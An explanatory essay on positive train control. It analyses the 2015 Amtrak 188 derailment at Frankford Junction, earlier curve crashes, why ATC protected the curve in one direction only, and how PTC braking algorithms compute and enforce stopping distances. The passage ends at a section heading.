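# Positive Train Control and Hard Limits for Learned Controllers

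## What happened at Frankford Junction, and why did the speed depend on memory?

Positive train control (PTC) is a safety system that slows or stops a train when the engineer (the driver) fails to do so. US law requires it on certain lines to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excess speed, entry into track work zones, and movement through a switch set the wrong way. The engineer drives as usual while the train stays within its limits, but if the train exceeds them, the system brakes regardless of what the engineer does.

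The same arrangement exists outside railways, and general terms make the cases easier to compare. A controller is the person, program or trained model that chooses the speed or action from moment to moment. A hard envelope is a fixed set of allowed states, enforced by a mechanism that the controller cannot overrule. Designers now build such envelopes around learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training on data or reward rather than from hand-written rules.

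The derailment of Amtrak Train 188 in Philadelphia on 12 May 2015 is a well-documented case of a controller without an envelope. The train was traveling from Washington to New York when it entered a curve at Frankford Junction at 106 mph, where the limit was 50 mph. Eight passengers died. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, had installed PTC there but was still testing it.

### How an engineer knows the speed limit

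Speed limits on a main line vary with the place, the type of train and sometimes the day. A civil speed restriction is a permanent limit based on a feature of the track, such as a sharp curve. The railroad lists these restrictions in a timetable. It announces temporary limits in bulletins, which crews review at a briefing before the trip.

The limits also change often along the route. Three days after the accident, an investigator asked Brandon Bostian, the engineer of Train 188, how he normally drove out of Philadelphia, and offered him a chart. Bostian doubted that it would help and recited the limits himself. PhillyVoice's *Transcript* (2016) of the interview lists them for his type of train as 30, 40, 30, 70, 60, 70, 65, 80, 50, 60 and 110 mph. The sequence starts at 30th Street Station, and the 50 is for the curve at Frankford Junction, about eight miles away. Some other trains had a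 limit of 70 mph on the straight where his had 80.

Investigators explained at a later hearing that Amtrak did not post speed limits along these tracks because freight trains, Acela expresses and ordinary passenger trains all had different ones (PhillyVoice, 2016). Bostian said he did not look for signs anyway, because in his experience many were missing, wrong or meant for another type of train.

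Engineers must memorise a route's speed changes and landmarks before they can qualify to drive it. *Technology implications of a cognitive task analysis for locomotive engineers* (2009), which drew on interviews and cab rides with engineers, found that a new territory can take four to five months to learn well enough to think ahead and drive smoothly. A passenger train may need a mile or more to stop, so engineers who wait to see a curve before braking will brake too late. They use landmarks to judge when to brake instead. For the Frankford curve, Bostian usually began braking about half a train length before a set of signals at a place called Shore. His other cue was the bridge of an elevated railway. He said that at night he could see the bend in the rails only from a car length or two away.

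Equipment can back up the engineer's memory. Automatic train control (ATC), which is older than PTC, sends speed codes through the rails to a display in the cab and brakes the train if the engineer does not comply. Amtrak used it mainly to enforce signals. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Emergency Order Under 49 U.S.C. 20104* (2015), issued after the accident, ATC did not usually enforce civil speed restrictions below the general maximum for the territory. PTC does enforce them. At Frankford Junction, ATC enforced the curve's speed limit for southbound trains but not for northbound ones such as Train 188.

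Amtrak's locomotives typically also carried an alerter, a device that checks that the engineer is still responding. An alerter can detect that an engineer has fallen asleep or collapsed, but not that he is awake, busy with the controls and mistaken about where he is. Bostian was the only engineer on the train, and Amtrak normally ran passenger trains with one person in the cab. Slowing a northbound train from 80 to 50 mph that night depended on one person remembering.

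### The evening of 12 May 2015

Bostian was 32 and had qualified as an engineer in California in 2010. He moved to New York in 2012, spent about a year learning the new territory, and then made roughly one round trip a day, five days a week, which adds up to several hundred runs through the curve. On 12 May, the last day of his working week, he drove a train from New York to Washington in the afternoon, had about an hour for dinner, and signed on again at 6:30 p.m. for the trip back.

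Train 188, a locomotive with seven cars, left 30th Street Station shortly after 9 p.m. On the radio, the engineer of a commuter train belonging to SEPTA, Philadelphia's regional transit authority, was talking to a dispatcher. A rock had shattered his windshield and covered him with glass, and he had made an emergency stop. The dispatcher asked several times whether he needed medical help but could not get a clear answer. The exchange lasted about six minutes and included about two dozen messages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB* (2016).

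Bostian had reasons to listen. A colleague in California had once gotten glass in the eye after hitting a tractor-trailer, and Bostian was concerned for the SEPTA engineer. He was also about to pass the stopped train on the next track, and in a second interview, six months after the accident, he explained that its crew might have climbed down in the dark to inspect it without telling anyone. In PhillyVoice's second *Transcript* (2016), he says he radioed that he was coming through, got no reply, and sounded his whistle far more than usual. He then rang his bell past the platforms of North Philadelphia station, about three miles before the curve. At the first interview, that was the last thing he could remember before the wreck.

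After North Philadelphia, the track goes through a 65 mph curve and then onto the straight, where the limit is 80 mph. Train 188 passed 70 mph about 65 seconds before the wreck and 100 mph about 16 seconds before it. Bostian applied the emergency brake as the train entered the 50 mph curve at 106 mph. The train had slowed only to about 102 mph when it derailed seconds later. It was about 9:21 p.m., dark and dry, with ten miles of visibility.

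The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, counted 253 people aboard: 245 passengers, five Amtrak employees on duty and three off duty. According to the NTSB's *Derailment of Amtrak Passenger Train 188*, eight passengers died and 185 other people were taken to hospital, 46 of them with serious injuries. Four of those who died were ejected through windows that failed as the cars tipped over and slid on their sides.

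### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB presented its findings at a public meeting on 17 May 2016. The staff's slides, also titled *Derailment of Amtrak Passenger Train 188*, list what they had ruled out. The equipment had passed its inspections and its records showed no defects. Nobody had reported an object hitting the window of Train 188. Toxicology tests were negative, and investigators found no medical condition and no sign that Bostian had used his phone. His schedule had given him adequate time to rest.

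The passengers' safety depended on Bostian's attention. The board said the probable cause was his acceleration to 106 mph "due to his loss of situational awareness", likely because the SEPTA emergency had drawn his attention away. Pilots and engineers use "situational awareness" to mean knowing where they are, what is going on around them and what comes next.

The staff described the mistake in two slightly different ways. On one slide, they suggested that Bostian had forgotten his next task, which was to run at 80 mph and then slow for the curve. That would explain why the train entered the curve at 80 mph, but not at 106. Duy Nguyen, a passenger who broke bones in his back in the derailment, made a similar objection after the meeting, saying that a distracted person would be inclined to slow down. The other description explains the acceleration. The limit rises to 110 mph beyond the junction,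 and the acceleration was consistent with a belief that he had already passed the curve, as Progressive Railroading's *Amtrak engineer's distraction led to deadly derailment, NTSB finds* (2016) reported. If so, his speed was within the limit for the track he thought he was on.

The evidence for this is indirect because Bostian, the only person who could have confirmed it, had a concussion and could not remember. The NTSB's chief medical officer, Mary Pat McKay, said such amnesia is not unusual after a blow to the head. By the second interview, Bostian had recovered some fragments. He thought he remembered coming out of the 65 mph curve, easing off at 70 by mistake, realising that the limit was 80, and opening the throttle again, but he warned that the memory might be from an earlier trip. If it was from that night, he still knew where he was at 70 mph and lost track of his location within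 roughly the next minute.

That would agree with the board's timing, which puts the end of the radio exchange less than a minute before the derailment. It agrees less well with Bostian's recollection that he heard no more of the conversation after passing the SEPTA train, which he did before North Philadelphia. The board's timing probably deserves more weight than the memory of a man with a head injury. But the distraction theory depends on that timing, because a longer gap between the last message and the curve would have given Bostian more time to work out where he was.

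Some other details fit poorly with the board's explanation. Bostian listed another curve, with a 60 mph limit, between Frankford Junction and the 110 mph track, so he would have had to believe he was past two curves, not just one. He also said that nobody looking through the windshield would mistake the approach for straight track, because at night the far side of the curve looked like a "black abyss". Prosecutors later said that right after the crash he told a passenger exactly where they were, although he remembered not knowing where he was when he called 911.

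Robert Mongeluzzi and Tom Kline, lawyers for 32 injured passengers, called the board's conclusion speculation. Kline thought it equally plausible that Bostian had sped up to get out of a neighbourhood where people were throwing things at trains. That would explain the speed on the straight, but not why an engineer who knew the curve was coming would enter it at twice the limit while sitting at the front of the train. The board's account has gaps, but it is more likely because it doesn't assume he was that reckless.

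### Memory for what comes next

Prospective memory is psychologists' term for remembering to do something later. Unlike recalling a fact to answer an exam question, it has to happen without a prompt. An engineer who has to brake in two miles must remember to do so at the right moment, while doing other work.

Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues (2003), in *Forgetting of Intentions in Demanding Situations Is Rapid*, tested how well people remember such intentions over short delays. Forty students worked through a series of quick computer tasks. When the screen turned red, they had to wait until the current task ended, 5, 15 or 40 seconds later, and then press a certain key. Half of the students also had to monitor a stream of digits. The experimenters interrupted some of the 40-second delays with another 15-second task. Students often forgot to press the key while monitoring digits and after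 interruptions, at rates the researchers considered significant for real workplaces. In two further experiments, rehearsing the intention or forming a specific plan to carry it out did not reduce the forgetting.

External reminders seem to work better. In a 2005 NASA study, *A Task Interrupted Becomes a Prospective Memory Task*, Dodhia and Dismukes gave people 20 blocks of questions and interrupted five of them with a different block. Participants then had to press a key to return to the block they had left. In the basic version, the next block began 2.5 seconds after the interruption, and nothing on the screen showed when to go back. People returned more reliably when they saw a four-second reminder at the start of the interruption, when a message announced its end, or when they had a pause of 8 to 12 seconds before the next block. On the approach to Frankford Junction, Bostian's only reminders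 were landmarks, and NTSB investigators thought darkness had left him fewer of them.

Interruption also seems to weaken people's general grasp of a situation. In *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) had 44 new graduates in air traffic control guide simulated aircraft to a landing, and interrupted half of them with a phone call of about 15 seconds. The interrupted group's situational awareness averaged 73.18, against 86.36 for the others. Participants rated themselves, so these scores are weaker evidence than a count of mistakes would be.

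Bostian had done his task hundreds of times, unlike the participants in these experiments, and long practice probably makes lapses rarer. But his distraction lasted six minutes rather than 15 seconds, and it concerned someone who might have been badly hurt.

### Cause or contributing factor

The board adopted its finding by three votes to one. The finding listed the lack of PTC as a contributing factor in the accident. The vice-chair, Bella Dinh-Zarr, voted against it because she wanted the lack of PTC named as the probable cause, and Wanek-Libman reported in *NTSB* that she had proposed an amendment to do so. She asked, "Why does our probable cause focus on a human's mistake" when government and industry had left a known hazard alone for decades? The other members replied that the engineer is responsible for operating the train safely and that PTC is a backup for when the engineer falters.

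Nobody on the board disputed that PTC would have prevented the derailment. The chairman, Christopher Hart, who voted with the majority, said that it would have, and that "every person, no matter how conscientious and skilled, is fallible". The train would have slowed if either the lapse had not happened or PTC had been operating, so by that test both the lapse and the lack of working PTC were causes. The members disagreed about responsibility, and about where a finding should direct people's attention.

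The choice has practical consequences. An opinion article, Brookings' *After derailment, NTSB blames the engineer, not Amtrak*, asked why a lack of safety systems could not be a cause if a lack of attention could. It also argued that the multitasking training the board recommended does not work. Rehearsal and planning failed in the experiments by Einstein and colleagues, which gives that complaint some support, though those were short exercises with students, not professional training. The board also recommended equipment and procedures to help engineers keep track of their location where PTC was not yet working.

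Amtrak accepted liability and in 2016 agreed to pay $265 million to the victims. Philadelphia's district attorney declined to bring charges, and judges twice dismissed the case, but in 2022 Bostian stood trial. He faced a charge of involuntary manslaughter for each of the eight deaths, nearly 250 charges of reckless endangerment, and a charge of causing a catastrophe. The jury acquitted him on all counts in less than 90 minutes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Brandon Bostian, engineer during fatal 2015 Amtrak crash, found not guilty* (2022). The judge had not let the jurors hear about Amtrak's liability or about technology that could have prevented the derailment, according to WHYY's *Amtrak engineer Brandon Bostian found not guilty in 2015 deadly train derailment*.

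Prosecutors had argued that rock-throwing was common and that the two trains hit by rocks or other objects that night had stayed on the rails. Most engineers cope with such evenings, as Bostian had until then. Vantuono's *Amtrak 188 engineer distracted before wreck, says NTSB* quotes the NTSB's description of him as a "qualified, experienced, and apparently alert engineer", and Amtrak had never disciplined him for an operating infraction. But a clean record over several hundred runs cannot rule out a lapse that happens once in a thousand runs. The general pattern is that a capable controller has a rare lapse and no independent check catches it.

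## Why was the curve protected in one direction only?

ATC covered all four main tracks at Frankford Junction and could have slowed Train 188, but Amtrak had set it to enforce the curve's limit only for southbound trains. Amtrak chose this after an earlier crash, using a calculation that was correct but depended on an assumption about how fast northbound engineers would drive.

### How ATC slowed southbound trains

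ATC exists mainly to keep trains apart, so its codes normally depend on the traffic ahead, not on the shape of the track. To make ATC enforce a speed limit on a curve, a railroad installs a code change point, where the cab signal drops to a slower indication even when the line ahead is empty.

Southbound trains approached on track with a 110 mph limit, and the signal system slowed them to 45 mph before the curve, according to Philadelphia magazine's *A Simple Signal Change Could Have Prevented Amtrak 188 Crash*, which summarised a factual report by the NTSB's signal investigators. Northbound trains had an 80 mph timetable limit that nothing enforced. The only automatic limit on their speed was the locomotive's governor, which allowed 125 mph.

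### The crash at Back Bay

The southbound protection followed a crash in Boston on 12 December 1990. An Amtrak train entered a curve with a 30 mph limit at about 76 mph, derailed, and hit a commuter train on the next track at Back Bay station. Nobody died, but the NTSB's *Derailment and Collision of Amtrak Passenger Train 66* (1992) lists 453 injuries.

An apprentice supervised by a qualified engineer was driving the train, and began to brake near Ruggles Street station, less than a mile before the curve. Amtrak officials and other engineers told investigators that he should have started about half a mile earlier, at a landmark called the Pickle Factory. The train had reached 109 mph on track with a limit of 100. In simulations, ordinary full braking from Ruggles Street at that speed could not slow the train below 59 mph, roughly the speed at which it would tip over in the curve.

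The NTSB criticised Amtrak for having "relied completely on the engineer's ability to be ever cognizant of his location". The apprentice later asked the board to reconsider his share of the blame. NTSB's *Response to Petition for Reconsideration* (1999) attributed the probable cause to the supervising engineer instead, but kept Amtrak's lack of advance warning devices as a contributing factor.

After the crash, Amtrak changed the signal before Back Bay and reviewed the other curves between Boston and Washington. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Report HQ-2015-1052*, on the Philadelphia derailment, describes the test that Amtrak used. Amtrak compared the normal approach speed for each curve with the speed at which a train would overturn there. It added a code change point wherever a train would overturn if the engineer failed to slow down. Ten curves met that test.

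### Calculating the overturning speed

A train going around a curve accelerates toward the centre of the curve at v²/R, where v is its speed and R is the curve's radius. US railroads measure the sharpness of a curve in degrees, the angle through which the track turns over a 100-foot chord. A four-degree curve has a radius of about 437 m. The Frankford curve measured 4 degrees 2 minutes, so its radius was about 4 m shorter.

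At 50 mph, or 22.35 m/s, the sideways acceleration is 22.35² / 437, which is about 1.14 m/s², or 0.12 g (0.12 times the acceleration due to gravity). Because the speed is squared, the figure climbs quickly:

| Speed | What it was at Frankford Junction | Sideways acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 50 mph | Limit in the curve | 0.12 g |
| 80 mph | Northbound limit before the curve | 0.30 g |
| 98 mph | Overturning speed | 0.45 g |
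| 106 mph | Speed of Train 188 as it entered | 0.52 g |
| 110 mph | Southbound limit before the curve | 0.56 g |
| 125 mph | Maximum allowed by the governor | 0.73 g |

People on the train feel this acceleration as a push toward the outside of the curve. The push acts at the train's centre of gravity, several feet above the rails, so it tends to roll the train over the outer rail. The train's weight resists this. As the train speeds up, weight shifts from the inner wheels to the outer ones, and the train starts to tip when the inner wheels carry no weight. At Frankford Junction, investigators found marks on the inner rail that showed the wheels had lifted.

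Banking the track raises the speed at which this happens. The outer rail at Frankford Junction was 4¾ inches higher than the inner one, and the centres of the two rails on a standard track are about 60 inches apart. That is a slope of about 0.08, which cancels about 0.08 g of the sideways push. For a rigid vehicle, tipping begins approximately when

v² / (gR) − slope = (half the distance between the rails) / (height of the centre of gravity).

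At 98 mph the left side is 0.45 − 0.08, or 0.37. Half the distance between the rails is 30 inches, so the centre of gravity would be about 81 inches, or nearly seven feet, above the rails. Real trains lean outward on their springs and tip sooner than a rigid vehicle, so the true centre of gravity was probably lower.

The mass of the train does not appear in the formula because the outward push and the weight are both proportional to it. The overturning speed depends only on the radius, the banking, the distance between the rails and the height of the centre of gravity. These stay nearly the same from trip to trip, and the engineer cannot change them. A railroad can therefore calculate the overturning speed of a curve once, for the equipment it runs there, and store the answer.

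### The flaw in the reasoning

The overturning speed was 98 mph, so Amtrak's test gave different results for the two directions. A southbound train would overturn if its engineer forgot to slow from 110 mph. If a northbound engineer forgot to slow from 80 mph, the ride would frighten the passengers, but the train would still be 18 mph below the overturning speed. So Amtrak protected only the southbound approach.

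Joseph Boardman, then Amtrak's chief executive, gave a similar explanation after the derailment. *The century-old tech that ensures train safety* (Morris, 2015) reports his guess that Amtrak had expected northbound trains to be going more slowly because they had just left Philadelphia. One unnamed source in rail construction told Morris that the northbound hardware would have cost less than $40,000, and that Amtrak's planners saw automatic controls as an intrusion on engineers' autonomy. The official reports explain the decision without relying on that source's account.

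The reasoning about the northbound track went like this:

1. The limit before the curve is 80 mph.
2. An engineer who forgets to brake will therefore enter the curve at 80 mph.
3. The train overturns at 98 mph.
4. Forgetting to brake will therefore not overturn the train, so the curve needs no automatic protection.

The mistake is in step 2. With an 80 mph limit, the train will reach the curve at 80 only if the engineer follows the limit. Amtrak was deciding where to put a device for engineers who fail to obey a speed limit, but it assumed that they would obey the one just before the curve.

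The 18 mph margin allowed for some speeding. The Back Bay train had been 9 mph over its limit, and a northbound train at Frankford Junction could have been 9 mph over and still stayed upright. Amtrak may have thought this margin was enough for ordinary speeding, and that an engineer was very unlikely to both go far above 80 mph and forget the curve. If each lapse happened once in 10,000 trips and the two were unrelated, they would coincide once in 100 million trips.

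But the NTSB thought Bostian had probably mistaken his location, and that mistake would have made him disregard both the 80 and the 50 mph limits. When one mistake causes both lapses, they coincide as often as the mistake occurs, which in this example is once in 10,000 trips rather than once in 100 million. Train 188 went from 80 to 98 mph in roughly 20 seconds.

The protection on the ten curves that did get it was also designed for trains arriving at normal speed. The slower signal lasted for a time calculated to let such a train slow to the curve's limit, or at least to well below the overturning speed. A train arriving faster would have had more speed to lose in the same time.

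A hard envelope has to be designed around everything the controller is able to do, including what it is not supposed to do. For the northbound track, that meant finding how fast a train could be going at the curve if the engineer ignored every limit on the way. This speed could be below 125 mph, because a locomotive takes time to accelerate. It depends on the locomotive's power, the train's weight, and the distance from the last place where something enforced a lower speed. Amtrak could have calculated it, just as it had calculated the overturning speed. Train 188 showed that it was at least 106 mph.

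There is a reasonable argument for protecting only some curves. A code change point slows every train that passes it, including those whose engineers would have braked anyway, and southbound trains had to drop to 45 mph for a curve that allowed 50. The Federal Railroad Administration accepted that coding ATC this way might not be feasible everywhere. A railroad with limited money and track capacity would sensibly start with the ten curves where a single missed slowdown could overturn a train. But Amtrak went no further at Frankford Junction for more than two decades, even though the work was quick. After the derailment on a Tuesday night, Amtrak had the northbound protection in place before trains started running again the following Monday (Federal Railroad Administration, 2015).

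### Spuyten Duyvil and the 20 mph test

Seventeen months before the Philadelphia derailment, another engineer broke two speed limits through one lapse. On 1 December 2013, a Metro-North commuter train was heading for Grand Central Terminal in New York. Near Spuyten Duyvil station in the Bronx, the limit fell from 70 to 30 mph for a sharp curve. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Derailment of Metro-North Passenger Train 8808* reports, from event recorder data, that the train reached 70 mph with the throttle fully open and kept accelerating. About a minute later it entered the 30 mph zone at 79 mph, then derailed at 82 mph, killing four people.

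The engineer later said he had felt "dazed" looking at the track ahead. NTSB's *Metro-North Railroad Derailment* (2014) concluded that he had fallen asleep because of undiagnosed severe sleep apnoea, made worse by a recent change of shift. Metro-North had ATC, but had not coded it for the curve.

Amtrak's test from the 1990s might not have singled out the curve at Spuyten Duyvil either. The Federal Railroad Administration measured the curve at 6.5 degrees, a radius of about 269 m. A train at the 70 mph approach limit would have had a sideways acceleration of about 0.37 g, compared with 0.51 g at 82 mph. The tipping point at Frankford Junction was 0.45 g. If it was similar at Spuyten Duyvil, which depends on the banking and the equipment, a train obeying the approach limit would have stayed upright and the test would have passed the curve as safe.

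The federal response used a simpler test that did not consider overturning speed. That December, the Federal Railroad Administration issued Emergency Order 29, which required Metro-North to find every place on its main tracks where the maximum authorized speed for passenger trains dropped by more than 20 mph. Metro-North then had to modify ATC or other signals to enforce the lower limit. Until it did, a second qualified employee had to ride in or next to the cab at those places, ready to apply the emergency brake. Metro-North changed the signals at Spuyten Duyvil within nine days of the derailment, and later did the same at five other curves and five movable bridges.

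Northbound trains at Frankford Junction had to slow by 30 mph, so that approach would have easily met the order's test. But the order applied only to Metro-North. Other railroads received an advisory that urged more training, more checks on engineers and better communication among crews, but none of these measures would automatically brake a train.

Emergency Order 31, of 21 May 2015, applied the test to Amtrak. It required Amtrak to enforce the 50 mph limit for northbound trains at Frankford Junction, and gave it five days to list every main track curve on the Northeast Corridor where the speed limit was more than 20 mph below the "maximum authorized approach speed". Amtrak then had to submit a plan for enforcing the limits at those curves. If signal changes were not feasible, it could propose other procedures, such as having a second employee confirm the slowdown by radio. The order exempted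 track where PTC was already in use. Congress later applied a similar test to all intercity and commuter passenger railroads, and to bridges and tunnels as well as curves. The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, required those railroads to survey their systems by 3 March 2016.

The 20 mph test is more cautious than Amtrak's old one, since it covers curves where a train at the normal approach speed would stay upright. But under both emergency orders, the posted approach speed still determines which places are protected. The Federal Railroad Administration had reason to doubt that trains kept to that speed, because NTSB investigators had found in 2013 that speeding on Metro-North was "not uncommon", which was one of the reasons for the first order.

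If Amtrak had set the northbound limit before the Frankford Junction curve at 70 mph instead of 80, the drop to 50 would have been exactly 20 mph, and the survey would have left the curve out. The track, the locomotive and the overturning speed would have been the same, and an engineer who thought he was on the 110 mph track would have opened the throttle just as far. The survey could also miss a curve where the limit fell in steps from 110 to 90, then 70, then 50, because no single drop would exceed 20 mph.

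The speed limits Bostian recited include four reductions, but only the one from 80 to 50 mph is large enough to count. The other three may well be harmless, because a small reduction often means a gentle curve with a high overturning speed. To find out, Amtrak would have to compare each curve's overturning speed with the highest speed at which a train could reach it, and neither order required that comparison.

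## How does positive train control slow a speeding train?

About once a second, PTC's onboard computer uses the train's actual speed to calculate how much distance the train would need to slow for each limit ahead. It applies the brakes when the train has little more than that distance left, so a faster train starts braking farther from a curve. Amtrak's older protection slowed trains at a fixed place, and it timed the slower signal for trains arriving at their normal speed.

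### From the limit to the brake

The software that decides when to brake is an enforcement algorithm. Dasher and Morrison (2020), in *Evaluation of PTC Braking Enforcement Algorithms for Passenger and Commuter Trains*, set out how such algorithms work and tested two of them for the Federal Railroad Administration. The computer repeats these steps throughout the trip:

1. It updates a list of targets. Each target is a place and the highest speed allowed there. For a curve, the speed is the civil speed restriction. For the end of the track that a dispatcher has cleared for the train, it is zero.
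2. It finds the train's position.
3. It measures the train's speed.
4. It predicts how the train would slow if the brakes came on at that moment. This prediction gives the braking curve, which is the highest speed at each distance from a limit from which the train can still slow in time.
5. If the train is getting close to the braking curve, the computer warns the engineer with a sound and a message on the display.
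6. If it predicts that the train will reach the target before it has slowed to the target's speed, it makes a penalty brake application.

The penalty brake uses the train's ordinary air brakes. A pipe full of compressed air runs the length of the train, and when the pressure in it drops, valves on each car apply the brakes. The penalty brake lowers the pressure at the same rate as normal braking. An emergency brake application lowers it faster, and some PTC systems can add one if they predict that the penalty brake won't be enough.

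A 2012 freight test shows how far ahead the warning and braking have to start. *Freight Train Positive Train Control Braking Enforcement Algorithm Research and Testing* (Pate, Anaya and Brosseau, 2019) reports that the railroad BNSF ran a train with 75 loaded cars, weighing nearly 12,000 tons, toward a stop target at 68 mph. The test was meant to check that the emergency brake would come on if the computer had inaccurate data about the train. The warning began about 3.3 miles before the target, and the penalty brake came on at 1.9 miles. With the emergency brake added, the train stopped 54 feet short of the target.

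The computer can enforce only the targets on its list. If a track worker asks for protection on the wrong track, PTC will keep trains out of the zone the dispatcher entered into the system but let them into the one where people are working, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Information Guide on Positive Train Control in 49 CFR Part 236* (2022).

### Two systems

The Federal Railroad Administration has certified five PTC systems. Two cover most of the network, and they differ mainly in how they determine where a train is and what lies ahead.

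| | ACSES II | I-ETMS |
|---|---|---|
| Full name | Advanced Civil Speed Enforcement System II | Interoperable Electronic Train Management System |
| Main users | Most railroads on the Northeast Corridor | Large freight railroads, Amtrak elsewhere, most other commuter railroads |
| Track data | Sent to the train by transponders on the track | Database carried on the locomotive |
| Position | Transponders, then distance travelled since the last one | Satellite positioning |
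| Signals and authorities | Cab signals or ATC in most places, plus radio | Radio |

A transponder is a small device fixed to the track that sends data to a train passing over it. ACSES II usually runs on top of cab signals or ATC, which still keep trains apart. ACSES II adds the civil speed restrictions that ATC mostly left out. It needs hardware at many points along every track, which is practical on a busy corridor. I-ETMS stores its map on the locomotive, so a freight railroad can cover thousands of miles with less trackside equipment, but the railroad has to keep the map correct.

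Positive train control measures a train's position and speed quite precisely, but predicting how the brakes will perform is harder. Dasher and Morrison estimated from earlier test results that nearly all position errors are within 11 feet and nearly all speed errors are within half a mile per hour.

### The braking curve at Frankford Junction

Suppose a train slows at a steady rate b, from speed v to a limit v_L. This takes a time of (v − v_L)/b, and the train's average speed meanwhile is (v + v_L)/2. Multiplying the two gives the distance it covers:

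d = (v² − v_L²) / 2b

Rearranging this gives the highest speed from which the train can still slow in time, when it is a distance d from the limit:

v(d) = √(v_L² + 2bd)

Where the limit begins, d is zero and the train may go no faster than v_L. The allowed speed increases with distance back from that point, but more and more slowly because of the square root. Designers of learned controllers use a related condition, which a later section explains.

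With an illustrative deceleration b of 0.9 m/s², a train slowing to 50 mph for the Frankford curve would need about 430 m from 80 mph and 970 m from 106 mph. The distance more than doubles, though the initial speed is only a third higher.

Those figures are too optimistic for a penalty brake. In the field tests that Dasher and Morrison collected, passenger trains stopping on level or nearly level track averaged roughly 0.35 to 0.7 m/s². Brakes also take time to build up, and the train keeps its speed for the first few seconds. If that delay is τ, the distance becomes

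d = vτ + (v² − v_L²) / 2b

The ACSES formula has this form. For trains of Amfleet coaches pulled by diesel locomotives, it gives the distance in feet, with speeds in miles per hour, as

D = 0.75V² + 11.73V − 0.75V_L²

The middle term is the distance covered in eight seconds. The other two terms correspond to a b of about 0.44 m/s², or about 0.49 m/s² without the 12.5% safety margin. Train 188 had Amfleet coaches but an electric locomotive, so its figures would have been somewhat different.

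| Speed when the brakes are triggered | Distance at a steady 0.9 m/s² | ACSES: eight seconds before braking | ACSES: braking, with margin | ACSES: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 mph | 430 m | 290 m | 890 m | 1,180 m |
| 85 mph | 520 m | 300 m | 1,080 m | 1,380 m |
| 106 mph | 970 m | 380 m | 2,000 m | 2,380 m |

With PTC working, Train 188 would never have reached 106 mph. Its recorded speeds suggest that it passed 80 mph about 1.6 km before the curve and 85 mph about 1.4 km before it. By the ACSES formula, a train at 85 mph needs 1.38 km to slow to 50 mph, so the train would have reached the braking curve at about 85 mph, more than half a minute before the curve in the track. PTC would also have enforced the 80 mph limit on the straight, but the 50 mph target at the curve would have been enough to slow the train in time. Safety at the curve would no longer have depended on Amtrak's assumption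 that northbound trains would obey the approach limit.

The gap between the posted limit and the overturning speed gives further protection. If the brakes had been only half as strong as the formula's designers expected, a train braked at 85 mph would still have entered the curve at about 68 mph, which is 18 mph over the limit but 30 mph below the speed at which it would tip over. A stop target has no such margin, because a train that passes a stop signal by a few feet may already be in the path of another train.

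### Why braking is hard to predict

The same passenger train can take different distances to stop from nearly the same speed. In one railroad's tests on a constant slight downhill, a 15-vehicle train took 3,853 feet to stop from 67.4 mph on one run and 4,061 feet from 67.2 mph on another.

Part of the uncertainty comes from the equipment, because brake pads vary in friction and air leaks from the pipe at its joints. The ACSES formula handles differences between trains by sorting them into types. A train that doesn't fit the passenger types, such as one with many baggage or express cars, gets a longer allowance for its brakes to build up. At 80 mph, this adds about 400 m to the distance it needs to slow to 50 mph.

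Freight trains are harder still, because their weight varies so much. Pate and colleagues compare two kinds of freight car that weigh 286,000 pounds loaded and 60,000 pounds empty. One kind has a device that reduces brake force when the car is empty, which keeps the wheels from sliding and allows stronger brakes when the car is loaded. Its brake force is 31,460 pounds loaded and 15,730 pounds empty. A car without the device has a brake force of 22,800 pounds in both cases. The onboard computer had data on how many cars were loaded, but not on which ones had the device. To be safe, it had to use a brake force near the lower figure for both loaded and empty cars.

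Trains need more distance to stop downhill because gravity works against the brakes. On a downhill grade of G percent, ACSES multiplies its braking distance by 4/(4 − G), apart from a small correction for curves. This doubles the distance on a 2% grade and multiplies it by about 13 on a 3.7% grade. At 4%, the formula implies that the train cannot stop at all.

Water, leaves or oil on the rail can reduce the wheels' grip, and once the wheels start to slide, stronger brakes don't help.

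Designers add a margin, called a target offset, to the predicted stopping distance. Its size depends on how often they are willing to let a train overrun the target. Traditionally, they chose an offset large enough that no train would, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Development of an Adaptive Predictive Braking Enforcement Algorithm* (2009). Later research set the more modest objective of showing, with 99% confidence, that a train would stop short of the target with a probability of at least 99.5%.

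### How the algorithms performed

Dasher and Morrison tested this objective mostly by simulation, since no railroad could run enough real trains. They used a Monte Carlo method, running the same scenario many times with randomly chosen conditions. Each simulated train approached a stop target at a set speed, with nobody braking until the enforcement algorithm applied the brakes. The researchers varied eleven conditions, including air temperature, pipe leakage, brake friction and errors in the recorded slope. They checked the model against field tests from five railroads, and most of its stopping distances came within 5% of the real ones.

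They also counted the trains that stopped much too early, which meant more than 1,200 feet short of the target for speeds of 30 mph and above, and more than 500 feet short for lower speeds.

| Algorithm | Stopped short of the target | Stopped much too early |
|---|---|---|
| ACSES, Amfleet trains | 99.90% | 63.00% |
| I-ETMS, passenger setting | 99.95% | 33.56% |
| I-ETMS, commuter setting | 99.78% | 12.90% |
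| Test algorithm with no target offset | 78–82% | less than 0.1% |

In the last row, which covers an algorithm the researchers wrote themselves, about one train in five ran past the target without an offset. Most of these overruns happened at 75 to 90 mph on downhill track.

ACSES overran in 95 of 99,400 runs, all at 10 mph on an uphill slope, and never by more than 26 feet. It avoided overruns by braking very early. From 90 mph on level track, it stopped trains more than 3,200 feet short on average. From 45 mph on the 3.7% downhill slope, where the slope formula multiplies the distance by 13, it stopped them more than five miles short.

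The 99.5% objective applies only after an engineer has failed to brake, so overruns should be much rarer than one in 200 approaches. But a single cause can defeat both the engineer's braking and the penalty brake, as one mistake about location probably defeated both speed limits at Frankford Junction. On a slippery rail, a train may slide too far even if the engineer brakes at the usual place, and the penalty brake then has to act on the same sliding wheels.

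We can learn little about that case from the simulations, because grip on the rail was not among the eleven conditions. The researchers considered whether contamination might make the grip differ between axles, and decided that the difference would be small. That may be right, but it does not cover a rail that is slippery under the whole train. The percentages are best read as results for trains with normal grip.

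### The cost of braking early

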